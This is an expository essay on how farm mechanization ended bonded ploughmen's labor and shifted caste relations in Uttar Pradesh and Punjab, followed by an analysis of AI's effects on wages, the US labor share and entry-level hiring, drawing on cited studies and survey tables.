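A halwaha was a ploughman, usually a Dalit, whom debt and custom tied to one landowner. *Rethinking Inequality* (Kapur, Prasad and colleagues, 2010) lists full-time care of the landowner's bullocks among his duties. Jagjivan Ram, a powerful Dalit politician of the 1960s and 1970s, called the halwaha a remnant of slavery. A man mortgaged himself for a few rupees, worked for his subsistence, and could not leave for a village that paid more.

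Landowners wanted a man all year because their bullocks had to be fed every day, even when there was no work for them. The bullocks pulled the plough before each sowing, trod the grain out of the cut wheat and hauled water from wells. Landowners also could not risk losing a ploughman at sowing time, when a two-week delay could ruin part of the crop. They met both needs by tying the man to them with a small loan he could never repay.

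The bullocks became unnecessary when diesel and electric pumps raised the water, machines threshed the grain, and tractors ploughed. A landowner who bought only a pump still needed bullocks for the plough. Once he could also buy or hire a tractor and a thresher, he had no reason to feed the animals or to keep a man bound by debt to look after them.

The tractor also changed who was willing to plough. Brahmins and Thakurs, the main landowning castes in eastern Uttar Pradesh, traditionally thought it degrading to hold a plough. They did not object to driving a tractor, and many now plough Dalits' fields for cash.

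As in the model of coercion, whether the halwaha gained from his release depended on what other work he could find. Dalit families usually lived in their own hamlets at the edge of the village, so they at least kept their homes, whereas a Mississippi sharecropper who lost his work also lost his cabin.

### Punjab's farm work, up and then down

Farm machines did not reduce the demand for labor at first. From the mid-1960s, during the Green Revolution, farmers in Punjab planted new varieties of wheat and rice that needed plenty of water and fertilizer. Pumps supplied the water and allowed a second crop each year, while people still cut the wheat and transplanted the rice by hand. Singh et al., writing about migrant labor, cite an estimate that Punjab's crops took 443 million days of work in 1971–72 and 503 million in 1985–86. Like the cotton gin, the pump sped up a step that had limited production,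 which created more work in the other steps.

Later machines took over those steps. Business Standard's *Altering Punjab's caste equations* reports that farm work fell 16 percent, from 479 million days in 1983–84 to 401 million in 2009–10. Machines now do almost all the work on the wheat crop, and only rice still provides much seasonal employment.

People who left Punjab's farms often found only casual work or none. In a survey of 150 farm households, a third of the cultivators who had given up farming did casual labor, mostly in construction, a fifth had no job, and only 5 percent worked for private companies. *Depeasantization in Punjab* (Singh and Bhogal 2014) describes small farmers who left against their will because expensive inputs had made small plots unprofitable. Dalit laborers, who had less land and schooling, probably did no better on average.

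But even poor jobs outside farming weakened the landowners' main weapon, the boycott. Sandeep Kaur, a young Dalit woman who led a campaign for village land reserved for her community, told Business Standard that Jats, the dominant farming caste, had once enforced boycotts that barred Dalits from Jat fields and left them destitute. This threat had lost much of its force over about twenty years. Her two brothers worked in construction in a nearby town, where the village's Jats could not dismiss them. The Jats still controlled the land, and that year's lease on the reserved plot went to a Dalit woman who, according to Kaur, was fronting for a Jat official.

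### A census of Dalit households in Uttar Pradesh

The most detailed evidence on the end of the halwaha comes from Uttar Pradesh, where Kapur and colleagues surveyed all 19,087 Dalit households in two blocks, or subdistricts, in early 2008. Dalits designed the questions and carried out the interviews, which covered matters that official surveys ignore, such as who removes dead cattle and whether guests of other castes will drink tea in Dalit homes. The eastern block, in Azamgarh district, was poor and remote. The western block, in Bulandshahar district, was almost 800 kilometers away, near Delhi, in an area that had benefited early from the Green Revolution.

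The table gives percentages. The village figures come from interviewers, who consulted residents, and are weighted by the number of Dalit households in each village.

| | East, 1990 | East, 2007 | West, 1990 | West, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages where upper-caste men plough their own land by tractor | 7.3 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Households with a halwaha | 32.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Households with a farm laborer | 76.0 | 45.6 | 46.1 | 20.5 |
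| Households that depend on migrants in cities | 14.5 | 50.5 | 6.1 | 28.6 |
| Households that sharecrop | 16.7 | 31.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| Villages where only Dalits lift dead animals | 19.1 | 0.6 | 72.6 | 5.3 |
| Villages where non-Dalits accept food or drink in Dalit homes | 1.7 | 72.5 | 3.6 | 47.8 |

In the east, tractors arrived and the halwaha, or ploughman, disappeared within the same seventeen years. Fewer families worked as field laborers, and more lived on money from the city or sharecropped.

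The figures for 1990 come from what people remembered in 2008. People may remember past hardships as more recent than they were, which would exaggerate the change after 1990. Kapur and colleagues found no consistent difference between the answers of household heads under and over 40, and almost nobody claimed to have owned a mobile phone in 1990. But they cite a small survey from 1991–92, which found that the halwaha had already disappeared from three other villages in eastern Uttar Pradesh. Either villages differed a great deal, or some families remembered the tie as lasting longer than it did.

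The survey also does not separate causes. Kapur and colleagues list tractors and irrigation, economic growth after the 1991 market reforms, the rise of a Dalit-led political party and exposure to the media as possible explanations, without choosing among them. A 1976 law had also made bonded labor illegal. Tractors might have pushed laborers out, or landowners might have bought tractors because their laborers were leaving, as planters did after the Mississippi flood.

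The growth of sharecropping suggests that at least some laborers left by choice. A landowner with a tractor and plenty of willing workers would do best to farm the land himself, as planters in the American South did in the 1930s. In Uttar Pradesh, landowners instead leased more land to Dalits. Kapur and colleagues think this was probably because Dalits with other sources of income refused to work as laborers on upper-caste land.

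### Carcasses and cups of tea

In the western block, the stigma against Dalits outlasted their economic dependence on landowners. By 1990, upper-caste men there ploughed with tractors in 97 percent of villages, and fewer than 2 percent of Dalit households had a member working as a halwaha, a ploughman tied to a single landowner. Yet in 72.6 percent of villages only Dalits lifted the dead animals of other castes, and non-Dalits usually accepted food or drink in Dalit homes in just 3.6 percent of them. This suggests that economic dependence was not all that sustained the rest of the caste order.

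The order was partly reversed in the eastern block, which is further evidence that the two could change separately. In 1990 only 19 percent of its villages still left dead animals to Dalits alone, although a third of Dalit households had a halwaha and hardly any upper-caste landowner used a tractor. Eastern Dalits were largely free of the most despised duty, but many were still in debt to a landowner.

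Some caste barriers barely weakened. By 2007 midwives of all castes delivered Dalit babies on equal terms in 90 percent of eastern villages but only 4 percent of western ones, although the west was richer and more mechanized. In a national survey of 2011–12 that Mosse cites, 27 percent of households admitted to practicing untouchability at home, for example by keeping separate utensils. Marriage has changed least. In the same year 95 percent of married women said they had married within their caste, a share that Cassan, in *The Economics of Caste*, describes as almost constant over time.

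### Migration and elections

In many places Dalits stopped lifting carcasses by refusing to do it, not because a machine took over the work. The Bahujan Samaj Party, a Dalit-led party founded in 1984, urged them to give up bonded work and caste duties, and in 1995 its leader Mayawati, a Dalit woman, became chief minister of Uttar Pradesh. A 1993 constitutional amendment also reserved seats for Dalits on village councils. *Agrarian Change in Uttar Pradesh*, a 2025 review of village studies, reports that when Dalits in Senapur, a village in the east of the state, stopped skinning dead animals and assisting at births, the higher castes retaliated through the land they leased to them.

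Money from the city made such reprisals easier to survive. By 2007 more than half of the households in the eastern block had at least one member living away, compared with 13.5 percent in the western block. A family with a son working on a building site in Delhi could still afford food if it lost a lease. Migration also left landowners with fewer people to hire, which raised wages and improved terms even for Dalits who stayed home. Their votes gave them some hope that the police and local officials would take their side.

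Mosse cites a study of district crime records for 2001–10 in which violent crimes against Dalits rose as their living standards approached those of the dominant castes. Attackers often burned visible signs of progress, such as houses, shops and vehicles. Courts convicted the accused in only 28 percent of cases.

Landowners also looked for workers who were easier to control. By 1999–2000, those in villages near Meerut, in western Uttar Pradesh, were hiring gangs of men from Bihar, a poorer state to the east. In Mirpur, also in western Uttar Pradesh, the local Dalits had largely moved to other work by 2018, and Jat landowners brought in people from tribal groups in central and eastern India on seasonal contracts to cut sugarcane. British planters in the Caribbean had used indentured workers from India for the same purpose.

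### Tied labor behind a tractor

Some ties between landowners and laborers remained after the halwaha disappeared. Researchers who surveyed Harevli, a sugarcane village in western Uttar Pradesh, in 2006 found that landowners used machines to prepare the soil but still needed people to cut the cane. To secure this labor, they leased tiny plots to Dalit families for a single rice crop and took almost 60 percent of its value as rent. The tenants also had to work for the landlord, collect fodder and tend his livestock, which was much of the work the halwaha had done besides ploughing.

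Evidence from Harevli suggests that the number of halwahas is too narrow a measure of dependence. A tractor frees a laborer only if the landowner needed him mainly for ploughing. Where harvesting still requires many workers, landowners have the same reason to bind them that cotton planters had before the mechanical picker.

Studies of fathers and sons also found little change. *Intergenerational Occupational Mobility in Rural India* uses the Foundation for Agrarian Studies' surveys of ten villages between 2005 and 2010. In seven of them, at least three-quarters of manual workers' sons were manual workers too. Dalit families were more likely than others to lose a better position. In Harevli, 61 percent of Dalit sons whose fathers had farmed or held skilled jobs became manual workers, compared with 13 percent of such sons from other castes.

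These results conflict less with those of Kapur and colleagues than they seem to. The category of manual workers includes both farm and non-farm laborers, so a halwaha's son who earned cash carrying bricks would count as having stayed in his father's occupation. His pay might be no better, but he could change employers. The surveys also left out sons who had moved away, and migration was the main route to a different life. The surveys do show that the men who stayed seldom moved beyond hard physical work.

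### Reserved jobs and wages

Since independence, India has reserved a share of government jobs and college places for the Scheduled Castes, the official name for most Dalits, and the Scheduled Tribes. These jobs gave some Dalits a salary that landowners could not cut off. But they were too few to explain the changes in Uttar Pradesh, where the share of Dalit households with a government job fell from 7.2 to 6.8 percent in the eastern block and rose from 5.0 to 7.3 percent in the western one.

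National data also suggest that quotas were not the main cause of the change in Scheduled Caste occupations. *Is Caste Destiny?* (Gang, Sen and Yun 2012) examines the occupations of rural households from 1983 to 2004. The occupations of Scheduled Caste households became more like those of other households, while those of Scheduled Tribe households did not, although both groups had the same kinds of quotas. The tribes often live in remote areas, which probably made many new jobs hard for them to get.

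*Convergence Across Castes* (Hnatkovska, Hou and Lahiri, 2023) finds that the average wage gap between these two groups and the rest of the population narrowed by 10.5 percent between 1983 and 2012, mainly because the two groups caught up in schooling. In the paper's model of the Indian economy, rising productivity alone produces 72 percent of this narrowing. The main cost of a school is its teachers, and their pay rose more slowly than incomes in general, so schooling became cheaper relative to family incomes. This most helped the groups for whom it had been most expensive. Reserved jobs may have made the gap smaller throughout the period, but in the model they hardly affect how fast it closed. Farm machines contributed to the growth in productivity, but the model does not isolate their share.

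*Does Liberalisation Reduce Labour Market Inequality?* (Gupta and Hui, 2025), a study of the market reforms, is less encouraging. It compares rural districts before and after India cut its tariffs in 1991. A district's exposure is the average tariff on the industries in which its people worked. If half of its workers were in an industry whose tariff fell by 60 points, and half in one whose tariff fell by 20, its exposure fell by 40 points. The study then tests whether Dalits, a term that here includes the Scheduled Tribes, did better or worse than their neighbors where the cuts were deeper.

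Dalits in districts more exposed to tariff cuts became slightly more likely to have work, but the work was worse. Each 10-point tariff cut lowered their chance of holding a professional, technical or managerial job by 0.1 percentage points relative to non-Dalits. The average district's tariffs fell by 58 points, which implies a relative loss of about 0.6 percentage points, when only about 2 percent of Dalits held such jobs. More Dalits in these districts learned to read, but fewer went on to higher education. The harm was greatest in states whose laws made it easy to hire and fire.

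The result for professional jobs is fragile, since it loses statistical significance once Gupta and Hui control for the Dalit share of each district's population, which they use as a proxy for the effect of reserved political seats. Because they compare districts with one another, they also cannot detect a gain that growth brought to the whole country. The wage gap could narrow nationally while Dalits in the most exposed districts fell behind in competing for the best jobs. Gupta and Hui's data end in 2000, before much of the migration that Kapur and colleagues recorded.

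### Women's farm work

When men moved out of farm work, women often stayed in it. In Mahatwar, a mostly Dalit village in the far east of Uttar Pradesh, Dalit men from laboring households averaged 5 days of farm work in 2006 and 148 days of other work, much of it drilling wells across several districts. In the same households, 95 percent of the women worked only in farming. Kapur and colleagues counted households rather than individuals, so they would have recorded such a family as having diversified.

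*Gendering Technological Change* (Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan, 2020) estimates that between 1999 and 2011, a 10 percent increase in mechanized tilling reduced women's farm labor by about 5 percent, and men's by much less. Women did not find more work outside farming to make up for it. The paper uses differences in soil to measure the effect. Tractor-drawn equipment is better suited to deep ploughing in loamy soil than in clay, so districts with more loam mechanized more for reasons unrelated to how many women wanted work.

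Women lost work mainly in weeding, which they usually did. Deep ploughing buries weeds before the crop comes up, so a machine that replaced a man's bullocks also eliminated his wife's work several weeks later. The estimate would be wrong if soil affected women's work in some other way, such as through the choice of crops, but the drop in weeding is what one would expect if the plough was responsible.

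Since the mid-2000s a national program has guaranteed rural households up to a hundred days a year of public work at a minimum wage. Mosse reports that it raised local wages and strengthened laborers' bargaining position. The program did not stop machines from reducing women's work. Dalit women had more to lose because they had worked for wages more often than women of higher castes. Dalit men who would no longer perform degrading duties also sometimes passed them to a wife or an elderly mother.

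### Trades that shrank

Factory goods took work from other village trades, just as tractors took it from people who ploughed by hand. Plastic pots replaced clay ones, and rubber shoes replaced the leather worker's. *A Division of Laborers* (Cassan, Keniston and Kleineberg, 2021) matches more than a thousand castes in a modern survey to the trades that colonial officials had recorded for them. In 1911, 48 percent of men in these castes worked in their caste's own trade. About a century later, 18 percent did. The share probably fell largely because agriculture shrank, since farming was the traditional occupation of many castes.

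Castes that lost a trade sometimes moved together into another. Almost a third of the Kulala, a potter caste, now work in the tobacco industry, which is too new to have a traditional caste association that would make the work shameful. Mosse describes potters who opened hardware shops and washermen who opened launderettes. These families did not have to share their new trade with a hostile higher caste, as Dalits did in the weaving sheds of Bombay. Relatives who had already changed trades could also teach the others and find them jobs.

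In other trades, caste and occupation remained linked. Men are still about three times as likely to work in their caste's trade as in another occupation, other things equal. Those who stay earn less than caste fellows who leave but more than outsiders in the same trade, so a young man has reasons both to leave and to stay. Cassan and colleagues estimate that ending the link between castes and trades, including the networks that go with it, would lower India's output by nearly 10 percent. That estimate assumes caste networks make people more productive. If the networks partly win work for their members by keeping others out, the loss would be smaller.

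### Why men still clean sewers

Sanitation and leatherwork came last in the ranking of occupations that Cassan and colleagues derived from the 1901 census. Cities have long been able to clear sewers with trucks that suck out sludge or blast the pipes with water, and Indian engineers have built a robot that works inside manholes. Yet men still climb into sewers and septic tanks, where poisonous gas kills dozens of them a year. Laws of 1993 and 2013 banned the manual removal of human waste, and the second also banned sending people into sewers without protective equipment. In 2024 government figures covering about 38,000 sewer and septic tank workers, about 69 percent belonged to the Scheduled Castes, which make up about 17 percent of the population.

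Cheap labor is part of the explanation. Suppose a contractor can pay two men 500 rupees each to clear a blockage or hire a machine for 1,500, and that one job in 5,000 ends in a death. In 2023 the Supreme Court set compensation for such deaths at 3 million rupees.

| | Men, contractor always pays compensation | Men, contractor pays one time in ten | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages or hire | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
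| Expected compensation per job | 600 | 60 | 0 |
| Total cost in rupees | 1,600 | 1,060 | 1,500 |

Contractors who can usually avoid paying for a death by blaming a subcontractor or the dead man himself send men into the sewers, but they would hire the machine if they expected to pay every time. The law makes little difference unless officials enforce it, and the families who would benefit are among those with the least influence over them. Narrow lanes and badly mapped pipes also keep trucks out of some neighborhoods, though city officials who cared enough could buy smaller ones.

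Caste keeps the men's wages low by limiting their other choices. Employers who know a man's caste may not want him in a kitchen or a shop, and other workers leave the job to him. Cassan and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist Suanna Oh in which many casual laborers refused tasks associated with a caste below their own, even when no one else would know. Families have also held on to permanent city posts for generations because they offer security and sometimes housing. Meanwhile, contractors have taken over much of the most dangerous work.

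Tractors spread quickly because landowners who bought them saved money and could drive them without losing status. Sewer-cleaning machines, by contrast, save the lives of workers who have no say in buying them, and their operators still handle sewage. When Delhi's water board hired 200 small sewer-cleaning trucks in 2019, it gave preference to former manual cleaners, their families and other Dalits as owners and operators. This kept the work within the same castes, though the cleaners no longer had to climb into the pipes.

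## How far AI lowers the value of human labor

Indian landowners stopped employing ploughmen once tractors became cheaper, and contractors still send men into sewers because men cost less than a machine. Employers can now make the same comparison for office work, programming and much else that no earlier machine could do. Labor-replacing AI, with or without robots, does a job's tasks in place of a person. How far it lowers the value of human work depends on how many tasks it takes over and on whether the remaining work becomes more valuable as a result.

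### The task model

Economists usually study automation with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. Production consists of many tasks, and employers give each one to people or machines, whichever cost less. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose that work, which is called the displacement effect. But the product also becomes cheaper, so employers sell more of it and need more people for the other tasks, which is called the productivity effect. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) explains that wages rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. Wages can also recover when employers create new tasks that people do better than machines, as happened when computers created a need for programmers.

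Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, buyers spend the same amount on each, and workers receive everything spent on the tasks they do. If workers do six of the tasks, the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is 60 percent. The hourly wage equals the labor share times the value of output per hour of work.

| Case | Tasks done by people | Tasks done by machines | Labor share | Output per hour | Wage |
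|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 60% | $100 | $60 |
| One task automated, large saving | 5 | 5 | 50% | $130 | $65 |
| One task automated, small saving | 5 | 5 | 50% | $110 | $55 |
| Small saving, plus one new task for people | 6 | 5 | 55% | $110 | $60 |

In the second row, the labor share falls by ten points, but output grows so much that the wage still rises by $5. Workers break even when output per hour reaches $120. The third row shows what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, in which a machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. In the last row, a new task brings the wage back to $60, although the labor share stays below its starting level.

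The cotton gin removed a bottleneck and is an extreme case of the second row, although slaveholders took the gain. The mechanical cotton picker replaced the workers.

### If AI can do all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, or compute. Some of this work is essential to growth, such as producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. The rest, such as crafts, hospitality and live entertainment, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. (Restrepo calls the essential kind "bottleneck work," which is a broader idea than the slowest step in production.)

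Restrepo shows that AI would eventually do all the essential work, though people might still do some of it too. Suppose AI did half of it and people did the other half. Compute would grow every year and the number of people would not, so the human half would limit the growth of the whole economy. Owners of compute would then profit by moving some compute into the human half. The argument that two countries both gain by specializing, even if one is better at everything, does not keep AI out of human work here, because compute keeps growing.

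From then on, an hour of a person's work is worth the compute it saves. Suppose replacing one worker takes 10 units of compute, each of which could produce $5 an hour elsewhere. No employer would pay more than $50 an hour, since compute could do the job for that price. An employer who paid less would lose the worker to a rival, who could offer a little more and use the 10 units elsewhere. With a million such workers, the economy would grow as follows.

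| Units of compute | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 million | $50 million | $50 | 50% |
| 90 million | $500 million | $50 million | $50 | 10% |
| 990 million | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 | 1% |

Nobody's wage falls in this example, but labor's share of income approaches zero because all further growth goes to the owners of compute. Supplementary work would not prevent this, since its wages are limited by the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers. If hotel workers earned more than that, hotels would replace them.

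Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers are equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. By that measure, total compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains, at which point the labor share would be about half. Reaching that point will probably take fewer doublings, because the estimate of the world's compute dates from 2023 and software can do many jobs with far fewer calculations than a brain performs.

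A more surprising result is that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Restrepo imagines some workers moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce, for the same pay. In a competitive economy this move could not raise total output, so these workers must already contribute, and earn, at least that much where they are. As with Domar's free land, the chance to produce for oneself puts a floor under wages. But the floor holds only if people can get the land, energy and materials they need, and AI companies would be competing for the same things. Restrepo acknowledges this and answers that people as a whole would not lose, because landowners would gain, but workers without land, such as Mississippi sharecroppers in the past, would not share in that gain.

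The transition to this future could also be hard for some workers. If compute is scarce, employers automate a task only when it becomes worthwhile, and wages adjust gradually. If nobody yet knows how to automate the task, a breakthrough can cut workers' pay suddenly by ending the premium for a skill that only they could supply. The change was gradual in cotton picking, where hand pickers' pay fell as machine picking became cheaper, much as Restrepo's limit on wages would predict.

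The most important assumption is that AI can do everything, including physical work through robots and work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo argues that a tireless AI doctor with enough compute would be so much better that few parents would insist on a human one for a sick child. But if even one essential task remained beyond AI, the people who could do it would become more valuable, as field hands did after the cotton gin, and their pay would rise with the economy. The labor share would also stop falling if compute stopped growing. Workers receive the full value of the compute they save only if employers compete for them, and Southern states once fined employers who did.

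### Arguments that pay will keep rising

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. More labor-intensive production gives workers a larger share of output, but it uses an economy's machines less, so there is less output to share. If markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker.

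They report that the American labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. By their estimate, the decline produced about 16 percent of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019. They find that the share is still above the level that maximizes wages in the United States and 11 other industrialized countries, so more automation would raise average wages in all 12. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share would raise wages by about 2.4 percent.

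These estimates have a serious weakness, which is that they depend on the unit used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, a 1 percent fall in the labor share changes the wage by (*s* × ln(*k*) − 1) percent, where *s* is the labor share and *k* is capital per hour of work. With a share of 0.6 and $250 of capital per hour, the wage rises by 2.3 percent. Writing the same capital as 0.25 thousand dollars makes the logarithm negative, and the wage falls by 1.8 percent. A real effect cannot depend on the choice of unit, so the formula is weak evidence about what more automation would do.

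The broader historical point is better supported, because American wages rose over decades in which the labor share fell. Autor and Kausik add that this reasoning fails if the share falls because powerful companies pay workers less or charge customers more, and that some workers could end up worse off even if the average wage rises. They and Restrepo both expect higher average wages and a smaller labor share, but Restrepo expects wages to stop growing once AI can do all the essential work.

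In Yango's model of the whole economy, AI also raises wages unless it is a very close substitute for workers. It would have to be a much closer substitute than machines are in standard estimates. But those estimates mostly describe earlier machines, and whether AI is a closer substitute is disputed.

New tasks are another reason for optimism. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. But new work does not always reach people at the bottom of a hierarchy. Bombay's mills created thousands of weaving jobs, and other workers barred Dalits from them. In Restrepo's scenario, AI could also do the new tasks, so they would help workers only as long as people did them more cheaply than AI.

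### The American labor share in late 2026

The labor share of American businesses outside farming was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The earlier figures below come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), S&P Global (2026), and Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Autor and Kausik's percentages are higher because they use a different series.

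| Period | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| Average for the 1980s | 62.4% |
| Average for the 1990s | 61.7% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Average since the start of 2020 | 55.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

A different measure of labor's share covers the whole economy and counts only employees' wages and benefits. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) puts it at 49.6 percent in the third quarter and reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929.

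Pay has still grown. Because the labor share fell from 63.9 to 52.7 percent, output per hour had to rise by 21 percent to keep average pay level. The bureau's growth rates imply that output per hour rose by about 39 percent between late 2007 and late 2026 alone. Average hourly pay, measured in the goods and services businesses sell, is therefore at least 15 percent higher than in 2000, as in the second row of the task example. But in the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent.

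Most of the decline happened before companies could have replaced many people with today's AI. Phillips's chart shows the labor share mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the fall since the pandemic follows the pattern of earlier business cycles. Like the declines after the two previous recessions, it came entirely from changes within industries, not from a shift of business toward industries that employ few people.

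Part of the recent fall in the labor share may not reflect what employers pay. The bureau counts import duties as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them, so higher tariffs lower the measured share. Haver Analytics, a data company that removes such taxes from its figures, concluded from data through early 2026 that the dramatic AI-driven decline many people expect "hasn't happened yet." Tax rules also distort the longer trend. According to econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall to business owners who report their own pay as profit to lower their taxes.

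### Machines or employers' power

Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger unions, think technology is mostly an excuse for slow wage growth. Their *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames policy decisions that weakened unions and let inflation erode the minimum wage. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, offer a way to combine the explanations. They argue that trade, technology and the growth of dominant companies reduced labor's share mainly by raising the cost of losing a job, which leads workers to ask for less. This is another effect of weaker outside options, and it fits what happened in American cities when factories closed and workers in other businesses lost an alternative.

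By contrast, the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds that technology played some role in the fall in labor's share of income since the pandemic, a fall that affected many industries. It finds less evidence that companies' market power grew on its own. Technology could also have strengthened dominant companies, which would make the two causes hard to separate.

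Studies that compare industries or regions at one point in time have found support for nearly every explanation of the decline in labor's share of income. Grossman and Oberfield (2021), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, warn that together these studies explain the decline "many times over." For example, a company that automates may take customers from one that does not, so automation can have a large effect on the first company's workers but a small effect on the whole economy. The same caution applies to any single estimate of how much of the decline AI has caused.

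Weak unions and a low minimum wage are a better explanation of why American workers received little of the recent growth than of what would happen if employers no longer needed most people. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute made a similar distinction in a May 2026 discussion. They described their level of alarm about AI as "pretty low," but granted that society would have to redistribute ownership if AI did make human labor much less valuable (Economic Policy Institute, 2026).

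### Hiring in jobs exposed to AI

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American output outside farming grew by 2.6 percent, while hours worked grew by only 0.2 percent. The productivity gains did not come from factories, where output per hour fell slightly.

AI's role in this is uncertain. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, but that AI explains little of the national increase since late 2022. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains largely predate AI.

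Mass layoffs have not followed the spread of AI. New claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest level in decades in early December 2026, according to International Business Times. But new claims come from people who lose jobs, so they don't show whether employers are hiring fewer people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied hiring and employment using a large payroll company's records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that after late 2022 the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by more than a tenth relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such relative decline.

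The timing also fits other causes, because interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found no measurable effect on average earnings or hours. The Economic Policy Institute calls direct studies of job losses "fairly neutral" and suspects that some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

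These findings can all be true if employers are slow to dismiss people but quick to leave entry-level jobs unfilled. Most of the evidence also describes AI systems from 2025 or earlier, which could do much less without supervision than those of late 2026.

### When AI might do everything

Forecasts of full automation differ by a decade or more. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, and AI's fast progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for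 full automation. He also saw about a 20 percent chance that an explosion in AI abilities would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

Part of this gap exists because they are predicting different events. Matching every expert depends on what AI can do, while automating all work also requires robots, energy and enough compute to make each replacement worthwhile. Patel's date for the first and Erdil's for the second could both be right. After John Rust tested his cotton picker in 1933, it took more than thirty years for machines to pick nine-tenths of the American crop.

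AI could make human work more valuable by removing bottlenecks before it replaces the same workers, as farm machines did in Punjab. Rising pay for people who work alongside AI would therefore be weak evidence that their work will keep its value.

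## Which groups AI has weakened or strengthened so far

A job's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Exposure shows where work is likely to change, but not whether workers gain or lose. An architect who uses AI may finish more designs and earn more, while a company may use AI to replace a typist whose job is just as exposed. So far, well-paid professionals have been the most exposed, but the clearest losses have been among young people seeking their first office job and among clerical workers, most of whom are women.

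### Who holds the exposed jobs

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranks British occupations by exposure to AI. Higher managers, professionals and technicians average the 69th percentile, while workers in skilled trades, personal services and sales average the 29th. Earlier automation mainly affected routine manual and clerical work.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, compared the quarter of US workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who had no exposure, such as cooks and dishwashers. It measured exposure partly by how people use Claude. The most exposed workers were 16 percentage points more likely to be women, 11 points more likely to be white and almost twice as likely to be Asian, and they earned 47 percent more.

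AI is unlikely to be the main cause of recent job losses among Black Americans, because college graduates hold most of the jobs exposed to AI. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the share of Black men without a college degree who had jobs fell from 55.6 to 53.3 percent between early 2025 and early 2026, while the share among Black male graduates rose from 75.4 to 77.6 percent.

### Fewer first jobs

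Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended their payroll study to June 2026, using records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Since November 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers still had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to complete tasks outright.

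The link to AI is uncertain. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Education could be a separate cause of the gap or part of how AI has its effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) checked the pattern against government records. Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent between 2022 and late 2025, relative to older workers and other industries. The same calculation gives declines of about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 percent for the 2008–09 recession and its aftermath. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those earlier periods, and this time they apparently did not.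 An ordinary slowdown could explain the size of the recent decline more easily than it could explain why older workers escaped it.

### Clerical workers and their alternatives

In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed 18 occupations that it expected AI to affect. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports what happened to them between May 2024 and May 2025. The table lists two of these occupations alongside the other measured changes.

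| Workers | Period | Change in employment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations | Nov. 2022 – June 2026 | −11% | +10% (same age, other occupations) |
| Most exposed tenth of industries | Since late 2022 | −1% | +2.5% (all workers) |
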